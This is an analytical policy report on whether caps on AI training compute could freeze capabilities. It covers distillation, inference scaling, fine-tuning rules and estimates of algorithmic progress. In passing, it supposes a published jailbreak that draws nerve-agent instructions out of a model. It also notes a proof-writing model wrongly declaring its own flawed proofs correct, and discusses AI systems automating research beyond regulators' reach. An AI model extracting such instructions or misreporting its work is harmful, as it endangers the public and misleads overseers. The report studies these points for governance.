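Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, so the student model sees worked solutions instead of discovering them by trial and error. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that a model with 3 billion weights trained on step-by-step reasoning did better at open-ended math than one with 14 billion trained on ordinary instructions and answers. Davidson and colleagues had earlier estimated that learning from a larger model gives a gain of about 10, using 2.5 percent of the training compute.

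Rivals can use distillation to catch up, and the leading developer might also use it to improve during a freeze, even with no stronger model to learn from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn copies of one base model into specialists in fields such as math, programming and web search, then trained a single general model on the specialists' answers. The general model was only slightly worse than each specialist in its own field, and a further round of reinforcement learning removed the difference. An exemption for narrow models would allow a developer to train the specialists, and an exemption for fine-tuning might allow the remaining steps.

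Distillation also passes on gaps in performance. *Beyond Compression* found that training mostly on English solutions improved a model's reasoning in other languages but left the gap between its stronger and weaker languages unchanged.

### Tools, agent software and teams

A model on its own only produces text. Agent software lets it open files, run programs, search the web and keep notes. Changing this software leaves the weights untouched, so it does not count as training under any of the proposed limits.

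The software around a model can matter as much as a new model. In Cursor's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8 percent on Terminal-Bench with Cursor's software, while OpenAI reported 77.3 percent. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI's safety filters refused three of the tasks in Cursor's test. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the example of Big Sleep, a Google system that connected a model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw.

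Standard tools add less as models improve, and most products already have them. But Goemans and colleagues think elaborate arrangements help stronger models more. Once somebody publishes a good design, anyone with access to the model can easily copy it, and the model's developer may not have tried that design before releasing the model.

Developers can also have several copies of a model divide a job and check one another's work. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain above 10 on a coding test for one such system, which used about 80 times as much inference as a single query. This figure doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from that of the extra attempts.

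Copies of one model are poor critics of each other unless someone trains them for it. Raschka's *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* describes how DeepSeek's proof-writing model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate checker could easily find the mistakes. DeepSeek trained the checker with reinforcement learning and trained another model to check the checker. After training against these critics, the proof-writer could judge its own work and kept improving its proofs through as many as eight rounds of revision. A rule against changing weights would have blocked that training, but it would still allow people to run teams of copies that hadn't been trained as critics.

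### Longer and parallel inference

A reasoning model gives better answers if it has more time. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or make several attempts in parallel and choose or combine the best. Ord finds that 100 times as much inference typically raises a score from 20 to 80 percent on reasoning tests, though on some tests the improvement stops earlier. Reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute for the same effect. But a developer pays for training once and for inference on every question.

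Post-training and extra inference partly substitute for each other. *Thomson* (2026) compares the two, starting from the published model Qwen3.5. Combining four parallel answers raised the original model's average score by 6.1 points, to 71.2. After post-training, a single answer scored 71.9 at about a quarter of the running cost, and combining four answers added only 2.0 points. The gains overlapped, so adding the separate figures together would have overstated the total. This is one answer to the question Davidson and colleagues left open.

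A freeze would free chips that existing models could use to think longer. On the figures in Dean and Larsen's illustration of an unrestricted company, moving all the research compute to customers would give them about 4.5 times as much as before. If customers asked the same number of questions, Ord's estimate implies that the model would score about 20 percentage points higher on a test where it now scores in the middle of the range. Companies would probably use much of the compute to serve more people, but a customer with a difficult or dangerous project could pay for longer thinking.

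Ord has written about what inference scaling means for governance since early 2025. In GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, he warns that limits on training compute may become less useful as more of a model's performance comes from inference. Inference is also easier to spread across several sites because it does not need one enormous data center. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he argues that heavy use of inference after release makes published or stolen weights less important, presumably because whoever has the weights also needs the chips to run them.

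Goemans and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They cite a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights that matched o3-mini, a much stronger OpenAI model, by combining repeated attempts in a new way. A criminal could therefore use a small published model instead of breaking into a guarded one. The two arguments concern different users. Somebody with a few chips can now match the larger models of a year or so earlier, but matching the best current system at full effort still takes a lot of hardware.

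The cost of running a model at any fixed level of capability is also falling fast, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, points out. DeepSeek, for example, altered an existing model so that each word fragment draws on at most 2,048 earlier ones instead of all of them, which greatly reduces the computation for a text of 128,000 fragments. The altered model performed about as well as before, and a company could spend the savings on letting it think for longer.

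### Where fine-tuning ends and new capability begins

Developers use the same procedures to fix a model's faults and to teach it new skills, so a regulator cannot distinguish permitted fine-tuning from forbidden improvement by the technique used. It could instead measure the compute used, test the resulting model, or forbid changes to the weights.

The simplest rule to state is that fine-tuning counts toward the cap, as it does toward the threshold in California's SB 53. The EU's law refers to the "cumulative compute" used for training, though Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that this wording captures what makes reasoning models capable. If a freeze counted fine-tuning, the developer of a model that reached the cap in its original training could not lawfully fine-tune it, even to repair it.

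A separate post-training allowance, like the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in the MIRI draft, avoids this. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to make its reasoning model R1, compared with 2.8 million to pretrain the base model. That is 5 percent of the total, or about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP if the chips do the same amount of arithmetic per hour in both stages. They probably do less during reinforcement learning, so R1 would have been close to the limit. R1 was one of the biggest advances of its year. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that a unit of compute spent on reasoning training yields a different amount of capability from a unit spent on pretraining. An allowance that is tiny compared with the original run can therefore permit a large gain.

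A rule for counting compute also has to account for the earlier models a new model was derived from. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list distillation and enlarging trained models among the loopholes in compute thresholds. A regulator could close the distillation loophole by adding the teacher's compute to the student's, but then a hobbyist's small model would exceed the cap if it had been trained on a frontier model's answers.

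Cursor's work also raises a problem for the inspectors. While training Composer 2, Cursor generated the model's attempts at tasks on separate clusters in the United States and Europe. Each cluster received weight updates through ordinary cloud storage, as compressed changes of a few gigabytes, and needed no direct connection to the training machines. The slow cables that Scher and colleagues propose would therefore do little to hinder the part of reinforcement learning that generates attempts, although the machines that adjust the weights still need fast connections.

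Re-testing after each update measures capability directly, but its main drawback is delay. Suppose a full set of tests takes two weeks and someone publishes a jailbreak that gets instructions for a nerve agent out of a popular model. The company could repair the model by the next day but could not release the repaired version until the tests were finished, so it would have to leave the faulty model in service or switch it off for every customer. Frequent testing also costs money, and developers might save up small fixes so they can test less often.

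Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers allow for abilities testers miss by asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which here would mean setting the limit far enough below the dangerous level to leave room for later improvements.

Locking the weights is the easiest rule to check, since an inspector only has to compare the file in use with a registered copy. It rules out reinforcement learning, distillation into the locked model, and continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works. It permits new tools, teams of models, and longer thinking. Companies could also still make some security fixes by updating the surrounding software and the separate classifiers they already run to detect misuse. But if a locked model was found to deceive its users, its developer could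 only filter its answers or withdraw it. The model's knowledge would also become dated, and nobody could enforce the lock on published weights.

Combining counting with testing would probably do the least damage. Developers could make small changes without a full test until the total across successive runs passed a set amount. They could release urgent security fixes immediately, as under Google's error budget, but the fixes would be tested afterward, and developers would be ordered to restore the old version if the model had become more capable. Even tiny updates would need this later test, because just 1,000 examples substantially improved one model's reasoning.

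### Safety research that also raises capability

Some safety methods are also among the most effective ways of improving a model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions using human examples and preferences. This took about 0.3 percent of the training compute, and Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and above 130 on some other language tests, though many tests showed none. More recently, DeepSeek trained V3.2 in reasoning, agent work and alignment with human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning, so an auditor could not have approved the alignment part and stopped the rest.

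Dean and Larsen's rule of counting such mixed work as capabilities work is hard to cheat, but under a strict freeze it would ban a lot of useful safety research. The AI Futures Project prefers to make companies publish how they use compute reserved for safety. A company that used it for capabilities would pay for all of the work and share the results with its competitors. The group would first reserve about 5 percent of compute, so that companies would do little harm even if they misused all of it, and raise the share once the system worked.

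Publication could also make safety research less relevant to the models that matter, because companies would be reluctant to run experiments on their best code if it might leak. In its modeling, the AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25 percent of effort to safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on them directly. That one-fifth spillover is acceptable if the aim is to slow progress, but under a freeze it would produce the steady progress that the rule was supposed to prevent, and publication would spread it to everyone.

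### Customer data and stockpiles

Post-training needs tasks and examples, and a company that serves millions of people constantly receives both. Auditors could easily miss a breach of the AI Futures Project's ban on training with customer data or purchased AI-generated data, because they would record the computing as service to a customer.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies record whether each customer job feeds into training, even if someone paraphrases the conversations first. In one of their examples, jobs that feed into training use 2 percent of all compute, and they count this as capabilities work. Auditors would have less evidence when a customer has paid the company not to keep records of the customer's conversations.

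A complete ban on training on user conversations would make new jailbreaks harder to fix, because the best examples of a jailbreak are the conversations in which it worked. A regulator could let companies keep reported incidents for safety training and require them to register each set. The regulator would need to limit how much data this exception covers, or companies could report a large share of ordinary conversations as incidents.

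Companies could also collect data before a freeze begins. For reinforcement learning, the most valuable data to stockpile is practice environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and automatic grading. DeepSeek built more than 1,800 of them, with 85,000 task prompts, for V3.2. Cursor runs its environments on ordinary computer processors, so companies could keep building and testing them during a freeze even if every AI chip were serving customers. Unlike a complete halt to training, a freeze that permits fine-tuning would let companies train on these environments immediately. A regulator could require companies to declare their datasets on the first day and allow training only on those, plus approved additions. Companies could then add no data without approval, but they could still use everything they had declared.

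### One base model after a year

DeepSeek's releases between December 2024 and December 2025 come close to a natural experiment in how far an existing model can improve. The company did not pretrain a new flagship from scratch in that time, and each later release built on the December 2024 model.

| Date | Model | What DeepSeek did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | Pretrained on 14.8 trillion word fragments, with little post-training | A strong general model |
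| January 2025 | R1 | Added reinforcement learning for reasoning | A serious alternative to the leading private models |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | Improved the post-training, and probably let the model think longer | About level with OpenAI's o3 |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Trained a successor of V3 further, to make long texts cheaper | Similar ability at lower cost |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | Trained specialists, distilled them and added more reinforcement learning | About level with GPT-5 |

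A version of V3.2 that generates longer reasoning reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. V3 cost about $5.6 million to train at two dollars per chip-hour, the rental price in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At the same price, the reinforcement learning for R1 cost about $300,000.

A rule against pretraining new models from scratch would have permitted every step. MIRI's post-training limit would probably have stopped V3.2, because DeepSeek's spending on post-training exceeded 10 percent of the pretraining cost. Before post-training, the company had also trained the model on another 944 billion word fragments, about 6 percent of the original amount. A ceiling on measured capability would have stopped the series at R1. If the weights had been locked, customers would have had V3 for the whole year, with better software around it.

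A company at the frontier in late 2026 could not expect a year like that. On the first day, post-training had taken only 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million chip-hours, so the easiest gains were all still available. Leading models have already had a great deal of post-training. Ord estimates that ten times as much reinforcement learning would add about 15 points on a test where the model scores in the middle of the range. For a model that has had as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, that would also raise total training compute to 5.5 times its current level, which a cap would forbid. The company could still let the model think longer, improve its agent software, and train it for particular trades. Cursor's 25-point gain came on a model that its developer had already post-trained, so a frozen frontier model would probably improve most in specialized skills.

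## How quickly do better algorithms get around a limit on training compute?

If a regulator caps every training run at *C* operations, and better methods make each operation *g* times as productive every year, a run at the cap has an effective compute of *C* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. Developers can then obey the cap and still train models that would once have needed many times the limit. Effective compute grows by a factor *F* in log *F* ÷ log *g* years. Published estimates of *g* run from about 3 to 60, so a tenfold increase could take anywhere from about seven months to about two years.

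| Gain in effective compute | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1 year | Under 7 months |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

The same figures show how long a low cap would keep permitted training runs from matching today's best model. The bottom row gives the time for a cap 1,000 times below that model's training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the largest training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than 100 times MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, so that limit falls at or somewhat beyond the middle row.

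### A cap at the frontier and a cap far below it

A compute cap set at today's frontier fails to freeze capabilities from the start, because the next model trained with the same compute will be better than the last. OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b in 2025 as it used for GPT-3 in 2020, and the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses comparisons like this to derive a *g* of 2 to 5.

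Compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If *g* is 3, their effective compute has been growing 15-fold a year and would still grow threefold a year under the cap. Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute doubles, so the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Progress would therefore continue at about 40 percent of its old pace, or about 60 percent if *g* is 10.

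*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gets a similar result from test scores. On its scale, the best models gain 0.55 points a year, and better algorithms alone would add about 0.3, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3 points a year, developers held to constant compute would take about two years to make an advance as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A cap on frontier training compute alone would therefore slow capability growth rather than freeze it.

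A cap set far below the compute used for frontier models takes longer to get around, because algorithms must first improve enough for permitted runs to match the models already in service. A ban on training any new general-purpose model stays effective for longer still, since better algorithms then help only with illegal runs and with whatever post-training the rule allows. But a limit on post-training compute also weakens as algorithms improve. If *g* is 10 for post-training, the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that MIRI would allow can achieve as much after a year as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could on the first day.

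### How researchers estimate the rate

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's error at predicting the next word in standard texts. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates this error *L* to the number of weights in the model, *N*, and the amount of training data, *D*:

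*L* = *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The researchers assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed amounts, and looked for the amounts that best fit the results. They found that the compute needed for a given error had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a *g* of about 2.7, which people usually round to 3. This estimate covers only pretraining.

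Over nine years this rate implies a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and his co-authors cautioned that they had not directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data, and that some methods might work only at large scale.

The *Rosetta Stone* study used harder tests and newer models. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the researchers combined 38 of them. Their method gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty, and predicts the score from the gap between the two. An old test and a new one can then share a scale, as long as enough models have taken tests in between. The researchers next assumed that

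ability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, each trained by a single recipe. Among the best models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168, so *g* is e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. Because *k* is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it matter a great deal. One Llama generation gives a *g* of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

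The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher 2025). Scher, the lead author of MIRI's treaty draft, measured progress more directly. For each level on an index of ten tests, he found the least compute anyone had used to reach it and measured how fast that record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold per year, and the average weighted by his confidence in each level was nearly 60-fold. Considering other evidence as well, he estimates 20-fold per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

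One of his levels shows a fall of 30,000-fold a year, which is hard to believe because much of the drop happened in about a week. Grok 3 reached the level first, using an enormous amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reached it with much less. A commenter suspected that two wasteful models, including Grok 3, accounted for the whole result, but when Scher removed them, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter also made two better objections: developers increasingly train for the tests, and reasoning models get part of their score from extra inference, which the method leaves out. Even so, when the two forecast how much compute would be needed a year later to match one DeepSeek model, the commenter expected a 13-fold fall and Scher a 20-fold one.

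Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed all these estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess, including post-training, is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though he acknowledges that this guess could easily change. He also concedes a serious criticism of the 2024 paper, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If that is wrong, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

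*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) supports a lower figure. It finds that the cost of getting a fixed result has fallen close to 3-fold a year for training, and also for inference after allowing for better chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that agreement between such figures is weaker evidence than it seems because they measure different things.

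### Catching up is faster than advancing

Some of the disagreement goes away when the question is specific. A regulator with a low cap wants to know when a permitted training run will match a model that already exists. Developers trying to match an existing model can train on its answers, and they know that its performance is achievable. Scher set out to measure this kind of catching up. In his example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about a tenth of the training compute.

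Distillation lets developers reach a known level of ability with less compute, but as Epoch AI points out, it does not take them beyond that level. Under a cap at the frontier, developers have no better model to distill from, so the lower estimates, from 3 to 10, fit better.

This makes a low cap weaker than it would be at the usual estimate of threefold a year. At Scher's rate of 20-fold a year, developers would close a 1,000-fold gap in 2.3 years instead of 6.3. They would probably slow down as they caught up with the best existing models. A freeze helps them catch up because it keeps those models in service for anyone to learn from.

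### Do small training runs benefit as much?

This arithmetic treats *g* as the same for large and small runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small models with old and new methods. They removed modern improvements one at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half the compute, and together the ones they tested reduced it by a factor of less than 10.

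The exception was the transformer, the network design that replaced the LSTM after 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error rate, and 29 times less to reach a lower one, which takes a larger run. The researchers extended the trend to 2023's training runs and got a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Two changes made up 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, progress over the same period may have been only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved.

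If they are right, a cap blocks future methods that help only in larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which capability under a fixed cap eventually stops rising, but adds that researchers might respond by finding methods suited to small runs.

The largest of the experiments used under 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the 3,360-fold figure extrapolates their results by more than four orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out most of the effect of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured part of that effect by training the standard model design of each year from 2019 to 2025 on the best public dataset of each year. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12 times the compute, while six years of better designs had the same effect as using only 3.7 times.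 The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year. At that value of *g*, overcoming a 1,000-fold gap would take 15 years.

Other evidence suggests that small developers have made much larger efficiency gains. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. But the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold in about two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included.

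The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they count different sources of progress. Patel and Han used neither synthetic data nor distillation, whereas the models in the larger survey could benefit from both. A small developer under a cap would gain little from new network designs and much more from good data and the answers of stronger models, at least until it caught up with other developers.

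A developer training at MIRI's cap would not be small in this sense. At the speed MIRI assumes, one H100 chip performs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP in about ten seconds. The cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a hundred million times higher, and well above the compute for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the full 3,360-fold gain. Every developer at the cap could use the methods that made today's models efficient. Scale dependence gives a regulator some hope about methods nobody has found yet, but it is no reason to expect the cap to hold for 15 years.

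### Lowering the cap each year

Lowering the cap as fast as algorithms improve would keep effective compute constant. If the cap starts at *C* and algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the cap after *t* years would be *C* ÷ *g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

To do this, the regulator has to know *g*. If it assumes 3 and the truth is 10, effective compute under the falling cap still grows 37-fold in three years. If it assumes 10 and the truth is 3, effective compute falls to a thirty-seventh in the same period, and the cap bans a great deal of harmless work. The estimate of *g* also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of increasingly large models can appear to improve by 63 percent a year against an LSTM and not at all against an ordinary transformer.

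A regulator could avoid relying on outdated measures by training a test model at the cap every year, using the best methods it knows, and lowering the cap whenever the model's score rose. The test would still miss methods that companies keep secret. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some major developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as a typical small developer.

Even with a perfect estimate of *g*, the cap eventually falls to amounts of compute that ordinary people own. By MIRI's figures, a single H100, which cost about $30,000 in 2025, does about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in a year. The third row of the table assumes a good gaming card is a tenth as fast as an H100.

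| A cap that starts at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP falls to what... | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 can do in a year | 3.2 years | 1.5 years | 10 months |
| 16 H100s can do in a week (10<sup>22</sup>) | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| One gaming card can do in a year | 5.3 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| One H100 can do in little more than a day (10<sup>20</sup>) | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

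MIRI chose 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP as the level at which developers need permission partly so that hobbyists would not break the rule by accident. Within a few years, the threshold for the ban would fall below that level. A higher starting cap would delay this, but not by much. A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP that fell tenfold a year would reach the level in the table's first row in three and a half years.

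Chips also get cheaper. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about 1,000-fold in five years. It concluded that limits on compute would slow the spread of AI capabilities but not halt it.

The regulator could stop lowering the cap if there were some amount of compute below which no method could produce a dangerous model. Nobody knows what that amount is, or whether a home computer could supply it. One reader of MIRI's post thought that 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. He sensibly concluded that a plan should not depend on such a limit, because nobody could enforce it.

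### Watching smaller clusters

As the cap falls, inspectors have to watch smaller groups of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worried about sites with around 5,000 chips, because a government could secretly link several of them over a network for one large run. MIRI's draft a year later set the threshold at 16 chips, and a falling cap would push it lower.

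Barnett suggests further measures against such distributed training. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for the traffic that a distributed run produces, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. He admits that a competent group might disguise its traffic. If one machine were enough to train a dangerous model, there would be no traffic to find. Barnett says compute limits would become unworkable if, for example, a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

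### Restricting research

The remaining option is to reduce *g* itself. Barnett thinks that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research, ideally only on work that makes AI more capable in general. (A cap might also slow research without any such law, by taking away the large experiments.)

Even with a research ban, the gamble that MIRI admits to has two parts. The first is that nobody can build superintelligence with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the methods known when the treaty takes effect. The second is that nobody can build it with illegally developed methods in runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which nobody inspects.

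Banning publication would be the mildest restriction. It would slow the spread of new methods to small developers and other countries, but the company that discovered a method could still use it. Banning the research itself would be stricter and harder to enforce. Barnett proposes tracking the leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which may be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. A government that recruited many of them for a secret program would risk being noticed. But researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and states that won't let inspectors into military data centers are unlikely to open their classified research programs.

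If most progress comes from data, a list of approved algorithms also leaves most of it unregulated. Much of the improvement that Patel and Han measured came from better ways of selecting web pages. A company could describe that work as search or spam filtering, and a regulator would have to approve datasets as well as code.

Interviews would not help if AI systems did the research. Patel and Han report the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that past improvements in data look like the kind automated researchers could find by trial and error. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid algorithmic progress using only inference, which a freeze permits. The regulator would then have to monitor what people use existing models for, as well as what they train.

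## Does stopping large training runs slow the research that makes AI better?

A ban on large training runs does little by itself to slow AI research, because researchers find better methods mostly through much smaller experiments. It could even speed up research by freeing the chips reserved for the next large run to test ideas. A freeze slows research substantially only if it also limits the resource that most constrains research. Specialists disagree about whether that resource is computing power for experiments or skilled labor, which AI systems increasingly supply.

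### People, chips and AI assistants

To improve a training method, somebody has to think of a change, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results. AI assistants do a growing share of this work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop, reports that the leading companies increasingly rely on AI for research, and that some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming.

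Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, relate these inputs with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × (*E*<sup>1−α</sup> × *L*<sup>α</sup>)<sup>λ</sup>

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. *A* is their present efficiency, *E* the compute available for experiments, and *L* the labor of researchers. The exponent α is labor's share of the work. A larger β means ideas get harder to find as methods improve, and a larger λ means extra effort produces more improvement.

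The dispute is mostly about α. Suppose λ is 1 and a regulator takes away nine tenths of a company's experiment compute. If α is 0, research slows tenfold, and adding AI researchers can't help. If α is one half, research slows about threefold, and ten times as much labor would make up the loss. That many people would be hard to hire, but the company might be able to get the labor by running more AI researchers.

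Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more compute makes it possible to run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. A limit on all research compute would therefore restrict both, but a limit on the size of a training run need not restrict either.

### If experiments are the bottleneck

Whitfill and his co-authors set α to 0 in their main analysis, so that only experiment compute matters. They note that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every seven months since 2019, and that OpenAI's research compute has grown at nearly the same rate. They assume the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, task length does too.

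OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Using these projections in the equation, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 without the slowdown. For success four times out of five, the forecast delay is seven years.

A freeze could hold experiment compute constant, a more drastic change than slowing its growth. According to the equation, progress would then taper off over several years. Setting β and λ both to 1 roughly fits the paper's figures, in which algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. With constant compute, algorithms would be about 4.8 times as efficient after three years, compared with 43 times if compute had kept growing. With both exponents set to one half, they would be about 8 times as efficient. If the regulator also cut experiment compute tenfold,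 they would be only about 1.4 times as efficient after three years with exponents of 1.

All this assumes that experiments are what produce better algorithms, and the evidence for that is thin. The researchers checked 30 results from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that task length rose with training compute along a similar slope in each. That supports a link between training compute and ability, but not the assumption about experiments. Historical trends can't settle the question either, because if labor grew about as fast as compute, the same proportionality would appear whichever one was scarce.

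Another estimate comes from a modified version of the AI Futures Project's simulation of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version. In the modified simulation, a tenfold cut to a company's research compute makes takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly automates its own improvement, last about six times as long, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. The baseline is a company whose compute stays constant at the old level, so the estimate leaves out any further slowdown from no longer buying chips.

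In this simulation, capability is a running total. Each day's training adds the number of operations performed, multiplied by the efficiency of that day's algorithms. A tenfold cut at first slows growth tenfold, but algorithms keep improving and each operation becomes worth more, so the pace partly recovers. It settles at a slowdown of

*N* = (*m* × 10<sup>φ</sup>)<sup>1/(1+φ)</sup>

where *m* is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If they get no harder, the slowdown is just *m*. If they get very much harder, it approaches the full factor of 10. With *m* at 4 and φ at 1, for example, it is about 6.3.

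Most of the interval's width comes from uncertainty about how fast algorithms are improving today. The figure for the importance of experiments is also a guess, based on a poll of AI researchers. The simulation assumes that a company can always build on its existing model. If some advances require training a new model from scratch, a company with a tenth of the chips would slow down more than the estimate implies.

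### If ideas need little compute

Past breakthroughs often took little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute the experiments used. The inventors of the transformer used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations to develop. Some of these were faster ways of doing exactly the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a whole model, although the tests could require many chips at once.

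Barnett then counted how many of the improvements would have fallen below various caps. A cap at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. The MIRI treaty draft leaves clusters of twice that size unmonitored, so without its separate restrictions on research, at least half of these improvements could have been developed without monitoring.

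The method has several weaknesses, which bias its result in different directions. Published papers rarely count failed experiments or the later tests that show whether a method works at scale, so researchers used more compute than Barnett recorded. But they had plenty of compute, and with less they would have run smaller tests and abandoned bad ideas sooner. Barnett also gave every improvement equal weight, so half the improvements on his list might account for far more or less than half the progress. The transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with much of the gain since 2012, was one of the improvements that needed little compute.

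However, experiments are using more compute. The compute used for each improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that took almost no operations. If that continued to 2028, the median improvement would take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress, though they would be 10 to 100 times below what the largest training runs used in 2025.

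His caps limit the total computation a developer does in a given period, such as 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a month. MIRI's limits apply to each run separately, so a laboratory could still do any number of smaller experiments, provided inspectors approved the ones that needed permission.

AI researchers could learn more from small experiments by designing them better and spotting mistakes sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and to make the calculations on their chips more efficient. He says AI cannot yet build its own successor without human help, but may be able to soon.

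Those everyday uses are weak evidence about whether AI can decide what to try. A direct test would be to give agents a fixed amount of compute and ask them to invent a training method as good as a recent human-made one they had not seen.

Companies with few chips provide some evidence of how much research depends on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If research depended on compute alone, we would expect that lead to keep growing. But followers can distill stronger models and copy published methods, so their record is weak evidence of how fast a company could advance with few chips and nobody to follow. DeepSeek did develop 5 of the 17 improvements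 that Barnett cataloged for its V3 model, although he warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

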